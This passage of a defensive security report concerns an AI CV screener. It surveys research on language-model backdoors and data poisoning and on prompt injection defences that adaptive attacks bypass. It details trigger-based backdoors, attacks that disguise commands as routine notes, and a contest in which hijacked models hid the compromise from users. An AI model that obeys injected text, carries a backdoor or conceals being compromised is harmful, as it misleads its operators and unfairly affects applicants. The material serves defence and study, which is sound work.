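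Poison without a trigger seems to fade more easily. When Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over a competitor, fine-tuning removed more of the bias from larger models than from smaller ones. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with model size. One likely reason is that clean fine-tuning repeatedly trains a model's ordinary answers, where a general bias shows up, but rarely includes the trigger that would expose a backdoor. The two teams also used different models and measures, so the comparison is loose.

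### Examples that look harmless

An attacker can plant a backdoor without putting any harmful answers in the training data for an auditor to find. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) took requests that a model normally refuses, added a single trigger word to each, and gave "Sure" as the complete answer. After fine-tuning, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights answered "Sure" to new harmful requests containing the trigger and then, up to about 80% of the time, continued with the harmful content. They mostly still refused requests without the trigger.

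About 50 such examples were enough in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000, for both model sizes. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned only to answer "Sure" and then stopped. When Tan and colleagues also removed all harmful requests from the training data, the smaller Llama model needed about 150 examples, and the attack worked around 20% of the time. They used one automated judge and few models, so the percentages may not hold for other models or judges. The experiment shows that a model can learn more from an example than its text contains, and a check for objectionable content would have passed all the answers in these examples.

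### Clean data can make poison stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data makes poison stronger. Most people would expect clean data to dilute the poison or, at worst, leave its strength unchanged.

A language model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that nobody could see in the text, if both started as copies of the same model. Clarke and colleagues' main experiment relies on this. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts with that first name and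 to none of the others.

Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned examples alone had no effect, so more training does not explain this result. In a dataset of fixed size, the backdoor was strongest when about 30% of the examples were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues explain it as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned examples the trigger and the task always appear together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the trait. The task is the more prominent feature and gets the credit. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. They put this into a simple statistical model, in which the share of the trait that shows up in response to the trigger is

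*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *k*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *k* is the number of clean ones, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists giving credit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500), the formula gives about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding clean examples that have nothing in common with the poisoned ones leaves it at 3%. A minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary, because with only 100, no amount of clean data raises the result above about 6%.

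The effect also occurs outside number lists. A small image classifier mistook 9.8% of marked test digits for sevens after training on the poison data, and 60.5% when the researchers added clean digits of the same kind as the poisoned ones. In a more worrying test, they trained a model on examples of gaming a scoring rule, all under one special instruction. Under that instruction, the model gave broadly harmful answers 6.7% of the time when trained on the poisoned examples alone, and 15.7% of the time with the most effective mixtures of poisoned and clean examples.

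These results come from small models and datasets that the team built for the purpose, and the team did not test pre-training. They also contradict the earlier results less than they first appear to. In their main fine-tuning experiments on harmful requests, Souly and colleagues and Tan and colleagues mixed in refusals of other harmful requests without the trigger, so those models already had a contrast of this kind. Checking data in batches can miss a backdoor, because a supplier's dataset can pass a trial training run and still produce one once the buyer mixes it with its own clean records.

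### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Firm evidence of real attacks is scarce, and much of what circulates as evidence concerns something else.

In the best-known recent case, a journalist spent 20 minutes writing an entirely made-up web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put the journalist first. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the journalist as saying that leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, that is far too quick for retraining. The chatbots almost certainly found the page through live web search, so the journalist planted false material in what they look up rather than in their training data, but the case still shows how little effort this can take.

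Security companies offer longer lists. Lakera, which sells protection against AI attacks, describes a case from January 2025 in which hidden prompts in public code ended up in a model's fine-tuning data. The model later followed the planted instructions whenever it saw a certain phrase. If the account is right, the case is close to the backdoors in the experiments, but Lakera is retelling other researchers' findings and describes no resulting damage. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* cites malware that researchers discovered in May 2026 in the most popular trending repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That is an ordinary software attack, however, and need not involve tampered weights. Vectra AI's other example was an experiment in which a medical model repeated errors after researchers replaced 0.001% of its training tokens.

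These cases are few, and none involves hiring. There may be so few because attackers prefer prompt injection, which is easier and lets them see at once whether it worked, or because a company that found a backdoor in its product would have little reason to announce it. The likelihood of poisoning in the screener's threat table therefore has to stay "unknown".

### The screener's hiring notes

Suppose again that the software company fine-tunes on notes about 50,000 candidates. The experiments suggest how many of those notes an attacker would have to write.

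| Experiment | Poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor | Share of 50,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, 7-billion model | 15 | 0.03% |
| Tan and colleagues, Llama models | about 50 | 0.1% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 | 0.1% to 0.18% |

A recruiter who writes ten notes a day would produce 50 in a working week. If the company allowed up to 0.5% of its notes to be doubtful, it would accept as many as 250, several times more than any of these attacks needed. None of the three experiments involved scoring CVs, and changing a graded score might take more examples than triggering a fixed response, but the company has no grounds to assume it would take thousands.

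Two studies come closer to the screener's task. *BadJudge* (2025) deals with models that grade other models' answers. Putting a one-word trigger in 1% of the grader's training data tripled the attacker's score. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, used poisoning to hurt applicants instead of helping them. They trained a model to refuse to summarise CVs from graduates of one university. A later step selected candidates from the summaries, so those graduates lost out, with a gap in selection rates of 27 percentage points. Identical CVs naming another university got through. The trigger here is an ordinary fact that honest applicants put on their CVs without knowing that it counts against them. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist has no reason to notice that these applicants are missing.

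About 500 notes might contain applicants' hidden text, which is more than any figure in the table, but most would not act as a backdoor because they share neither a trigger nor a rating. At the rates found in real CVs, only about 34 would include an explicit command, and the wording would vary. The risk would be greater if many applicants copied the same passage from an online guide. If an earlier version of the screener gave higher ratings to CVs containing that passage, those applicants would reach the shortlist more often and recruiters would write more favourable notes about them. The next round of fine-tuning would then strengthen the link between the passage and a high rating, which could create something like a backdoor that nobody had planned.

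The results on clean data matter here because the company combines notes from different employers, which have the same format and describe the same task. Each employer's notes may also have a distinguishing mark, such as a standard opening line. If one recruitment agency inflated its own candidates' ratings, a trial run on that agency's notes might show nothing unusual. The contrast with everyone else's honest notes would then teach the model to associate high ratings with the agency's opening line. Nobody has tested this on hiring data.

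How long a backdoor lasts depends on how the company updates the screener. If the company retrains from the licensed model each time and reuses all its old notes, every new version learns the backdoor again. If it continues training the existing model on new, clean notes, the backdoor will probably weaken, though in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues some of it remained at the end.

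## Protecting training data, bought-in models and document stores

Because a few dozen examples may be enough to plant a backdoor, the software company can't protect the screener just by keeping its training data clean on average. It has to find individual bad notes or limit what they can do. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. It gives detailed official advice, but the advice is not binding and covers AI in general rather than language models. ETSI's baseline standard, finalised in December 2025, also has principles on tracking assets, securing the supply chain and documenting data, models and prompts.

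### Prevent: recorded origins and restricted access

The NSA recommends a provenance database, a digitally signed record that people can add to but not delete from. For each note, the software company would record the employer, the recruiter, the date and any software that filled in part of the text. It would also store a hash, a short code computed from the note that changes if any character in the note changes. Recomputing the hashes before training reveals whether anyone has altered a note since it arrived. The NSA also advises that whoever revises the data sign the new version, and that a training run stop if the database fails its check.

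This costs little to run, but a record that nobody can erase conflicts with candidates' right to ask for deletion. The company can mostly avoid the problem by keeping the notes in ordinary storage and putting only record numbers and hashes in the permanent record.

A valid hash and signature show that a note has not changed, but the note may have been dishonest from the start. The recruiter who rates weak candidates as excellent would still sign those notes correctly. Limiting the dataset to ten notes per recruiter helps more, because one dishonest recruiter then falls short of the 15 to 90 examples that the fine-tuning experiments needed. However, the limit also shrinks the dataset. A company with 1,000 contributing recruiters would have to train on 10,000 notes instead of 50,000.

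Sources that anyone can edit are mainly a problem for the model supplier, but they also affect the software company if it imports, say, a public list of skills. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can time an edit to be copied before anyone corrects it. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, and it advises using only copies that a trusted party has checked. If a dataset is a list of web addresses, its publisher can include a hash of each page so that downloaders can discard pages that have changed.

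Neither remedy works for text gathered from the open web, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. For this kind of data, the NSA suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, and advises organisations that lack the resources to check the data not to use it. Checking for repetition offers little protection against an attacker who can automate posting, as in the comment-section attack that Graf and colleagues simulated.

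One piece of the NSA's advice now looks doubtful. If there are few poisoned examples, the agency suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers them and the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data made little difference, and Clarke and colleagues found cases where it made a backdoor stronger.

A document store needs the same records of who changed what, and each change to a scoring guide needs a second person's approval. Approval takes a few minutes and fails only if both people are careless or dishonest. The screener can also fetch the guide by job number instead of searching for relevant text. A search might pick out a planted document because it contains the right words, but with a job number the planted document has no effect unless it replaces the approved guide.

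### Detect: searching the data

The cheapest check is de-duplication, in which software groups identical or nearly identical passages. If 40 applicants copy the same hidden passage from an online guide and it ends up in recruiters' notes, the copies will show up as a cluster. An agency's standard opening line will too, so somebody has to look at the results. An attacker can avoid detection by rewording everything except a short trigger.

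Outlier search looks for examples that are unlike the rest. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean ones from a set of mathematics exercises, then tried to find them with three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example. The best result was 0.378 on F1, a measure that combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flags that were right, where 1 is perfect. The detector missed most of the poisoned examples, even though the researchers had set the detectors to flag 2% of the data, roughly the true share of poison, which a real defender would not know.

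A search designed for the screener could do better against simple triggers. Suppose one candidate in ten normally gets the top rating, but all 50 candidates whose notes mention an obscure training course get it. The probability of that by chance is 1 in 10^50. A program can easily list every phrase whose candidates nearly all got the top rating, and a person can review the list. Some entries will be legitimate, since a demanding qualification does attract strong candidates. The search will miss triggers that are not phrases, such as a style of writing.

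The company could also compare its notes with a small set that it has checked by hand. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys defences that use a small clean set and access to the model's weights to detect poisoned models or poisoned inputs. A simpler method is to train a basic rating model on 1,000 checked notes and look for large disagreements in the other 49,000. At five minutes a note, checking would take one person about two weeks. Recruiters disagree in good faith, so many flags will be false, and an attacker who adds the trigger only to strong candidates' notes will cause few disagreements.

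Screening of training data can fail against a determined adversary, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026).

Detection is easier in the document store, because the company can compare each guide with the last approved version. It can also rescore a fixed set of reference CVs after every change. If an edit described as a spelling correction changes several of the scores, someone should review the edit again.

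### Detect: checking a bought-in model

The software company usually cannot see the data its supplier used to train the model. The NSA advises buyers to ask for a certificate that the data contained nothing known to be compromised, but the certificate does not cover poison the supplier never noticed. The company therefore has to examine the finished model, and the checks it can run depend on its access to the model.

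| What the company has | Checks it can run | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Online access only | Pairs of CVs that differ in one fact; reference CVs after each update; comparison with another supplier's model | Triggers that nobody thinks to try |
| The model's files | The same, plus a hash check, a malware scan and scans for backdoors | Backdoors with varied outputs; triggers unlike any test prompt |
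| The files and the model they were fine-tuned from | The same, plus a comparison of the two models | Backdoors already present in the earlier model |

Testing a model with pairs of CVs that differ in one detail is useful even with online access only, because some triggers are ordinary facts. The backdoor of Al Mamun and colleagues worked against one university's graduates, so changing only the university on a CV would probably have exposed it. But these tests won't find a trigger that is an arbitrary string invented by an attacker, because no list of variations will include it.

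A company that has the model files can check their hash against the supplier's to make sure nobody replaced them on the way. It should also scan them for ordinary malware before loading them. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, the draft standard for Article 15, defines an attack that runs malicious code when a program loads a model.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model's weights without the tester having to know the trigger or the attacker's goal. It relies on three patterns. First, when a trigger appears, the model attends to it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output often becomes much more predictable. Second, backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the poisoned training examples when prompted with the special markers used to format chats. Third, part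 of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce these changes in attention and output.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be about 20%. The scanner was less reliable when the output varied. Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner does not inspect document stores.

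A backdoor that always gives the top score is close to a fixed output, so the screener might be one of the easier cases to scan. However, text extracted from a model trained on hiring notes may contain real candidates' details, so the company would have to protect the scan results.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a method that does not depend on memorised text. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and examines the prompts where the two models' internal activity differs most.

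They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored how near the top the relevant groups came, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The score was 0.78 for a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, against 0.18 for a random order. It was only 0.40, against 0.17, for a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary string, probably because ordinary prompts can resemble a topic but hardly ever resemble such a string. The researchers had included a few groups close to the triggers, assuming that any large collection would contain some. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's scanner on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak signs of memorised poison, which is a reason to use both methods.

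If the company also has the model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned, it can compare the two. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026) turned such differences into ranked lists of words. Their best method, which compares weights, put a word naming the backdoor among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, so this result is not a detection rate. All their models also came from a single model with 4 billion weights.

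An attacker can evade these comparisons. Training a model to show no trace of the backdoor on ordinary text defeated the methods that compare outputs or internal activity, and rearranging the model's internal units defeated the comparison of weights. The comparisons would also miss a backdoor in the original model, since both models would have it. They may therefore be most useful to the software company for checking its own work, where it could compare the finished screener with the licensed model. An obscure course name near the top of the list would be worth investigating.

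A supplier's good benchmark results do not replace these measures. *SilentCall* (2026) describes experiments in which models with a hidden backdoor in their tool use did better than a clean fine-tuned model on one safety benchmark.

### Respond and resolve: going back and retraining

Suppose an employer reports that three weak candidates who took the same course all came top. The company does not yet know whether this is an attack, so its first response should be reversible. It can set aside the notes that mention the course and return to a version of the screener trained before those notes arrived. This works only if it has kept the earlier version and knows which notes were used to train each version. The older version may rank candidates less well or be easier to manipulate in other ways, so recruiters should check more of its results in the meantime.

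The company then has to find the rest of the poison. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a way to trace bad behaviour back to training examples. Each example pushes the model's weights in some direction, and the method looks for examples that push them in the direction that would produce the bad behaviour. It needs little enough computation to run on a dataset of a million examples, and the paper suggests using it both to filter data before training and to investigate afterwards. The test data included insecure computer code that contained nothing obviously harmful but made the model behave badly in other ways. None of the data came from an attacker, however, so it is not clear how well the method would work against someone trying to evade it.

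Retraining from the licensed model without the suspect notes is the most reliable way to remove the effects of poisoned fine-tuning data. It costs much less than pre-training, though the company must also test the retrained model before release. Retraining does not remove a backdoor that was already in the licensed model. If there is one, the company has to wait for a new version from the supplier or change suppliers.

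Further safety training may not remove a backdoor, because without the trigger the model makes no unusual errors to correct. Searching for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training on those can make the problem worse. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work which found that this can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, making the backdoor harder to find.

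More specialised removal methods look promising. Huang and colleagues planted a second, known backdoor in an already poisoned model and then trained the model to ignore it, hoping that the original, unknown one would disappear too. Over 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action, so a defender who tries this should make that action harmless. After the researchers trained the known backdoor away, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

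The results come from one model with 8 billion weights and from backdoors not designed to resist removal. When the researchers planted up to four at once, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the model's internal activity after its behaviour returned to normal. Retraining is the better choice for poisoned notes, while removal makes more sense for a bought-in model that the company can fine-tune but cannot retrain from scratch.

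If someone poisons a scoring guide, the employer has to restore the approved version and rescore every applicant the screener assessed with the poisoned one. The employer may already have rejected some of them, and will have to decide whether to reopen the competition.

### Control: limiting how far poison spreads

Controls are meant for attacks that nobody has detected. The screener currently has few that would stop poisoned data from spreading, since one recruiter's notes can influence the scores of every customer's applicants.

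The company could instead train a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each employer's notes. A dishonest recruiter could then distort hiring at only one employer. But the company would have more adapters to test, and small employers might have too few notes to train a useful one. Those employers could share an adapter trained on notes that the company has checked by hand.

Releasing each new version to a few employers first, alongside the old one, also limits the damage. Any applicant whose rank changes sharply between the two versions deserves a closer look. Average scores are less informative, because a backdoor that affects a handful of CVs will hardly change them. The NSA suggests treating gradual changes in performance as natural drift and abrupt ones as a possible attack, but this test could miss such a backdoor if it is applied only to averages.

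### A vote with a mathematical guarantee

The NSA also recommends combining several models, on the grounds that poison may affect only some of them. That holds only if the models learned from different data. Levine and Feizi, in work from 2021 that Li and colleagues list among the defences applied during training, gave each model its own slice. For the screener, the method would work like this:

1. The company divides its notes into 100 slices by a fixed rule that depends only on the note itself, for example its hash.
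2. It trains a small model on each slice, without using anything from the other slices.
3. Each model votes on whether to shortlist an applicant, and the majority decides.

An added note reaches one slice, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 70 models vote to shortlist an applicant and 30 vote against. If 19 poisoned notes each change one vote, the result is still 51 to 49. Twenty could produce a tie. In general, with *a* votes for the winning side and *b* for the other, *m* added notes cannot change the result as long as

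*m* < (*a* − *b*) / 2

This holds whatever the attacker writes in the notes. Altering an existing note can count twice, because its new hash may move it to another slice and so change two models.

A guarantee against 19 notes is not enough if one recruiter can write 50. The company can solve this by putting all of a recruiter's notes in the same slice, so that they affect only one model. The 70 to 30 result then withstands up to 19 dishonest recruiters. Text that applicants plant can still reach many slices, because different recruiters may copy it.

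The method will probably make the screener less accurate, because with 50,000 notes each model learns from only about 500. Close votes get little protection, since a 52 to 48 result can withstand only one added note. The guarantee also covers only the effect of the poison, so the decision may still be wrong. If the company needs scores rather than votes, it can use the median of the 100 scores. With 19 poisoned notes, the median stays between the 31st and 70th lowest scores that clean models would have given.

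This suits a small model that ranks candidates from a table of qualifications and experience, because a company can train and run 100 of them cheaply. It works poorly for large language models, because each one would see only 1% of the text and be much worse at language, and running 100 of them on every CV would cost about 100 times as much as running one. Free text is also hard to put to a vote, since two good answers rarely use the same words. Even a unanimous vote of 100 models withstands at most 49 poisoned documents. To withstand 250, the number that was enough to poison a model in the pre-training experiments, a supplier would need more than 500 models that all agreed.

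Fine-tuning 100 copies of the licensed model would protect against poisoned notes but not against a backdoor in the model itself, which all the copies would share.

### A plan for the CV screener

Before the next training run, the software company could proceed as follows:

1. Compare the fine-tuned screener with a version that uses only the licensed model and the scoring guides. If the ranking is hardly any worse, stop fine-tuning, which closes the route through recruiters' notes completely.
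2. If the notes do improve the ranking, let the language model extract facts from CVs and train 100 small models on the notes to do the ranking, with each recruiter assigned to one slice. If that is too large a redesign, train a separate adapter for each employer and cap the notes per recruiter.
3. Accept notes only from named accounts, leave out passages pasted or filled in automatically from CVs, and record the source and hash of each note.
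4. Before training, search for repeated passages and for phrases that go with top ratings, and have someone read the results.
5. Prefer a language model whose files the company can download. Check the hash, scan for malware and backdoors, and stay on that version until a replacement has passed the same checks.
6. Require employers, in the instructions for use, to have a second person approve changes to scoring guides. Build the screener so that it fetches guides by job number and rescores the reference CVs after each change.
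7. Keep the previous version of the screener and practise returning to it once before launch.

A small company that cannot do all of this at once should begin with the scoring guides and the records of who wrote each note. Both are cheap, and without the records the company could not tell which notes to remove after an attack. The backdoor scans can wait a little if the model comes directly from an established supplier, but not if an unknown account uploaded it to a public site.

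## Training models to ignore injected instructions, and filtering inputs

An applicant can hide a command in a CV that manipulates the screener even if nobody has poisoned its training data. The software company can choose a model trained to ignore such commands, or try to filter them out before the model reads them. Both approaches stop many crude attempts, but a skilled attacker who can keep trying usually gets past them.

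### Why the cure for database injection does not carry over

Parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection, depend on SQL's grammar. For a query that finds every applicant with a given surname, the database's parser builds a structure with a command (find), a table (applicants) and a condition (the surname equals some value) before it receives the surname. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database treats it as the value and searches for applicants with that text as their surname.

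Ordinary language has no slot that separates instructions from data. "Rank candidates with a forklift licence first" is a command in an employer's scoring guide, but part of a work history in the CV of a former recruiter who introduced that policy at a warehouse. No parser could tell the two apart from the wording, because they differ only in who wrote the sentence and why.

Developers can put special markers in the model's input to show where the system prompt ends and outside text begins, and strip those markers from anything an outsider sends. This gives weaker protection than a parameterised query, because the model has only learned, from examples, that it should usually be less obedient to text after a certain marker. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably produced a usable separation. Training the model never to follow instructions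 in retrieved text would not work either, because the screener has to follow the scoring guides it retrieves.

### Does anyone expect a full solution?

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for one. David C also advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

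The laboratories largely agree. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". After training its Gemini models on attacks, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that "no model is completely immune" and that the aim was to make attacks harder and more expensive. Google describes protecting its Workspace office software as a continuous process of finding new attacks and improving the defences. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, gave the same architectural explanation in June 2026.

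AI companies' own test results support low expectations of these defences, though the companies also have some interest in keeping expectations low, since customers will then blame them less when an attack succeeds. Narisetty and colleagues report Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in simulated coding work. An automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The risk from a persistent attacker is therefore much higher than 4.7%. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured rate is lower, presumably because some cases are much harder than others.

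### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defence is to show the model which text came from outside. In spotlighting, the software puts markers around or throughout the untrusted text, or alters it in some other recognisable way. The provider then uses the system prompt to tell the model to treat that text only as material to work on. Prompt sandwiching repeats the real task after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the provider's own request last.

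The screener could put each CV between tags and then repeat the instruction to score it against the job description. A programmer could add this in an afternoon, without retraining the model. David C mentions Microsoft experiments in which marking made injection harder, and notes that even simple tags can help. But marking only works if the model obeys one more instruction, and the text in the CV can compete with that instruction like any other.

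### Training a ranking of whose instructions count

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of a model's instructions, with the system prompt first, then the user, then documents and tool results. The developer trains the model on examples in which these levels conflict, and rewards answers that follow the higher one. In the screener, the provider's scoring rules would outrank a recruiter's request to favour a friend, and both would outrank anything in a CV. Unlike marking the CVs, the ranking therefore also helps against direct injection.

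Ranking instructions is a tendency the model learns in training, and it has exceptions. Narisetty and colleagues report that known attacks, which nobody had adapted to the model, still scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks against GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, on a scale where 1 means that every attack worked. Ranking also doesn't stop a hidden list of skills from influencing the model, because the list contains no instruction to rank.

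### Training on attacks

Developers can also train a model on examples of prompt injection. StruQ, a method from 2024, splits each training example into an instruction field and a data field, and puts an injected command in some of the data fields. The model learns to answer as if the command weren't there. Meta SecAlign, a later model, was trained on pairs of answers to the same injected prompt to prefer the answer that ignores the injection over the one that follows it.

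Training a model to ignore injected instructions adds no running costs, and the model supplier can do it once for all its customers. The software company mostly has to take what the supplier offers. If the company then fine-tunes the model on hiring notes, it changes the weights produced by the supplier's training, so it cannot rely on the supplier's results without rechecking them.

This training works better when the example attacks are more varied. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that developers have usually built their examples from a handful of handwritten templates. A model trained on these learns to recognise the templates, so an attacker can get past it by rewording the same command as a status report or a note about company policy.

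### Screening the input

A filter is a separate program, usually a small language model, that reads each input before the main model does and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the input or sends it to a person for review. Developers train filters on harmless text and known attacks. Much of a filter's appeal is that the software company can add it to any model without the supplier's help.

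The simplest filters look for known phrases. David C warns against relying on them, because an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested prompt-shield, the author's own open-source filter, on three public collections with 8,276 attacks in total. The filter's pattern-matching rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to drop its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of the subtle ones that lacked such wording.

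Two less direct methods detect injections from how a model behaves when it reads the text. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text being checked. If the model doesn't repeat the key, something in the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the retrieved text, rather than the user's request, probably caused the call.

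### Good results on fixed attacks

Most of these methods did very well in their developers' published tests, which used static attacks, meaning injected texts written before the defence existed. A common source is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with attacks planted in the tool results. On AgentDojo's own attacks, spotlighting and sandwiching cut the attack success rate to as little as 1%, and the reported rate for Meta SecAlign was 2%.

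When a defence blocks an injected instruction, a real attacker can revise the text to get around it. This is called an adaptive attack. Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had bypassed eight defences this way, with success rates above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. For most of these defences, the attack success rates reported earlier had been near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

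The automated attacks that Nasr and colleagues used all follow the same loop. A program proposes some injected texts, tries them on the defended system, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the most successful texts. In another, the attacking model trains on its scores during the attack. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

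Two of the twelve defences were mainly for jailbreaks. The table gives the automated results for the other ten.

| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by origin | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the task | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% for each |
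| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Many of the successful texts didn't look like attacks. One effective approach against sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the system had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. The repeated request gave the model another reason to carry out that step. Against StruQ, the attacking program imitated the style of a system prompt. Some texts that passed the filters read like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also stop many real ones.

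On a subset of scenarios that both the automated search and the human participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues tested the defences on different tasks, so the percentages cannot be used to rank them. The attackers also had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the confidence score after each try. A job applicant normally sends one CV and hears back weeks later, if at all. But an applicant, or more plausibly a CV-writing service with many clients, could rent a similar model, give it the screener's likely instructions and practise on it.

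He and colleagues later found a smaller gap. On a small open model, the average success rate of the most successful attack on each defence was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Even that gap may be too large, because they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had picked as vulnerable.

### What newer defences add

He et al. developed their own method, RETA, in response to these failures. One model generates training attacks and earns a higher reward for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. The defended model learns to reason, after each tool result, about whether its next action follows from the user's task. After this training, each of six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of test cases, and the average success rate was between 3% and 4%.

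This is progress for agents, but it fits the screener less well. If a CV tells the screener to email other applicants' details to a stranger, that action clearly does not follow from a request to score the CV. An inflated score would not stand out in the same way, because the recruiter asked the screener to write a score to the database.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to behave as if injected text were absent. The first trains the model to produce the same output with and without the injected text. The second trains its internal activity to be the same just before it starts to answer. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the first method was better against static attacks, which on one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the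 second. But an attacker trained on the defended model succeeded 57.4% of the time against the first method and 37.0% against the second. A company choosing by the static results would therefore have picked the method that was weaker against this attacker. Neither method held up on Gemma-4-E4B, one of the four other models tested.

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) describes a filter that splits retrieved text into short passages and keeps those most closely related to the user's question and to one another, rather than looking for attacks. On long documents, at most 3.31% of static attacks succeeded, but the rate rose to 23.2% when the attacker knew the method and its settings. In a CV, such a filter would tend to keep a hidden list of skills copied from the job advertisement, because the list would be highly relevant to the job. It might also discard an honest applicant's explanation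 of a career break.

### The public contest

In a three-week public contest, 464 people tried to inject commands into 13 leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded. The contestants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to make the model take. In most scenarios, they also had to keep the model's final reply from revealing that anything had gone wrong.

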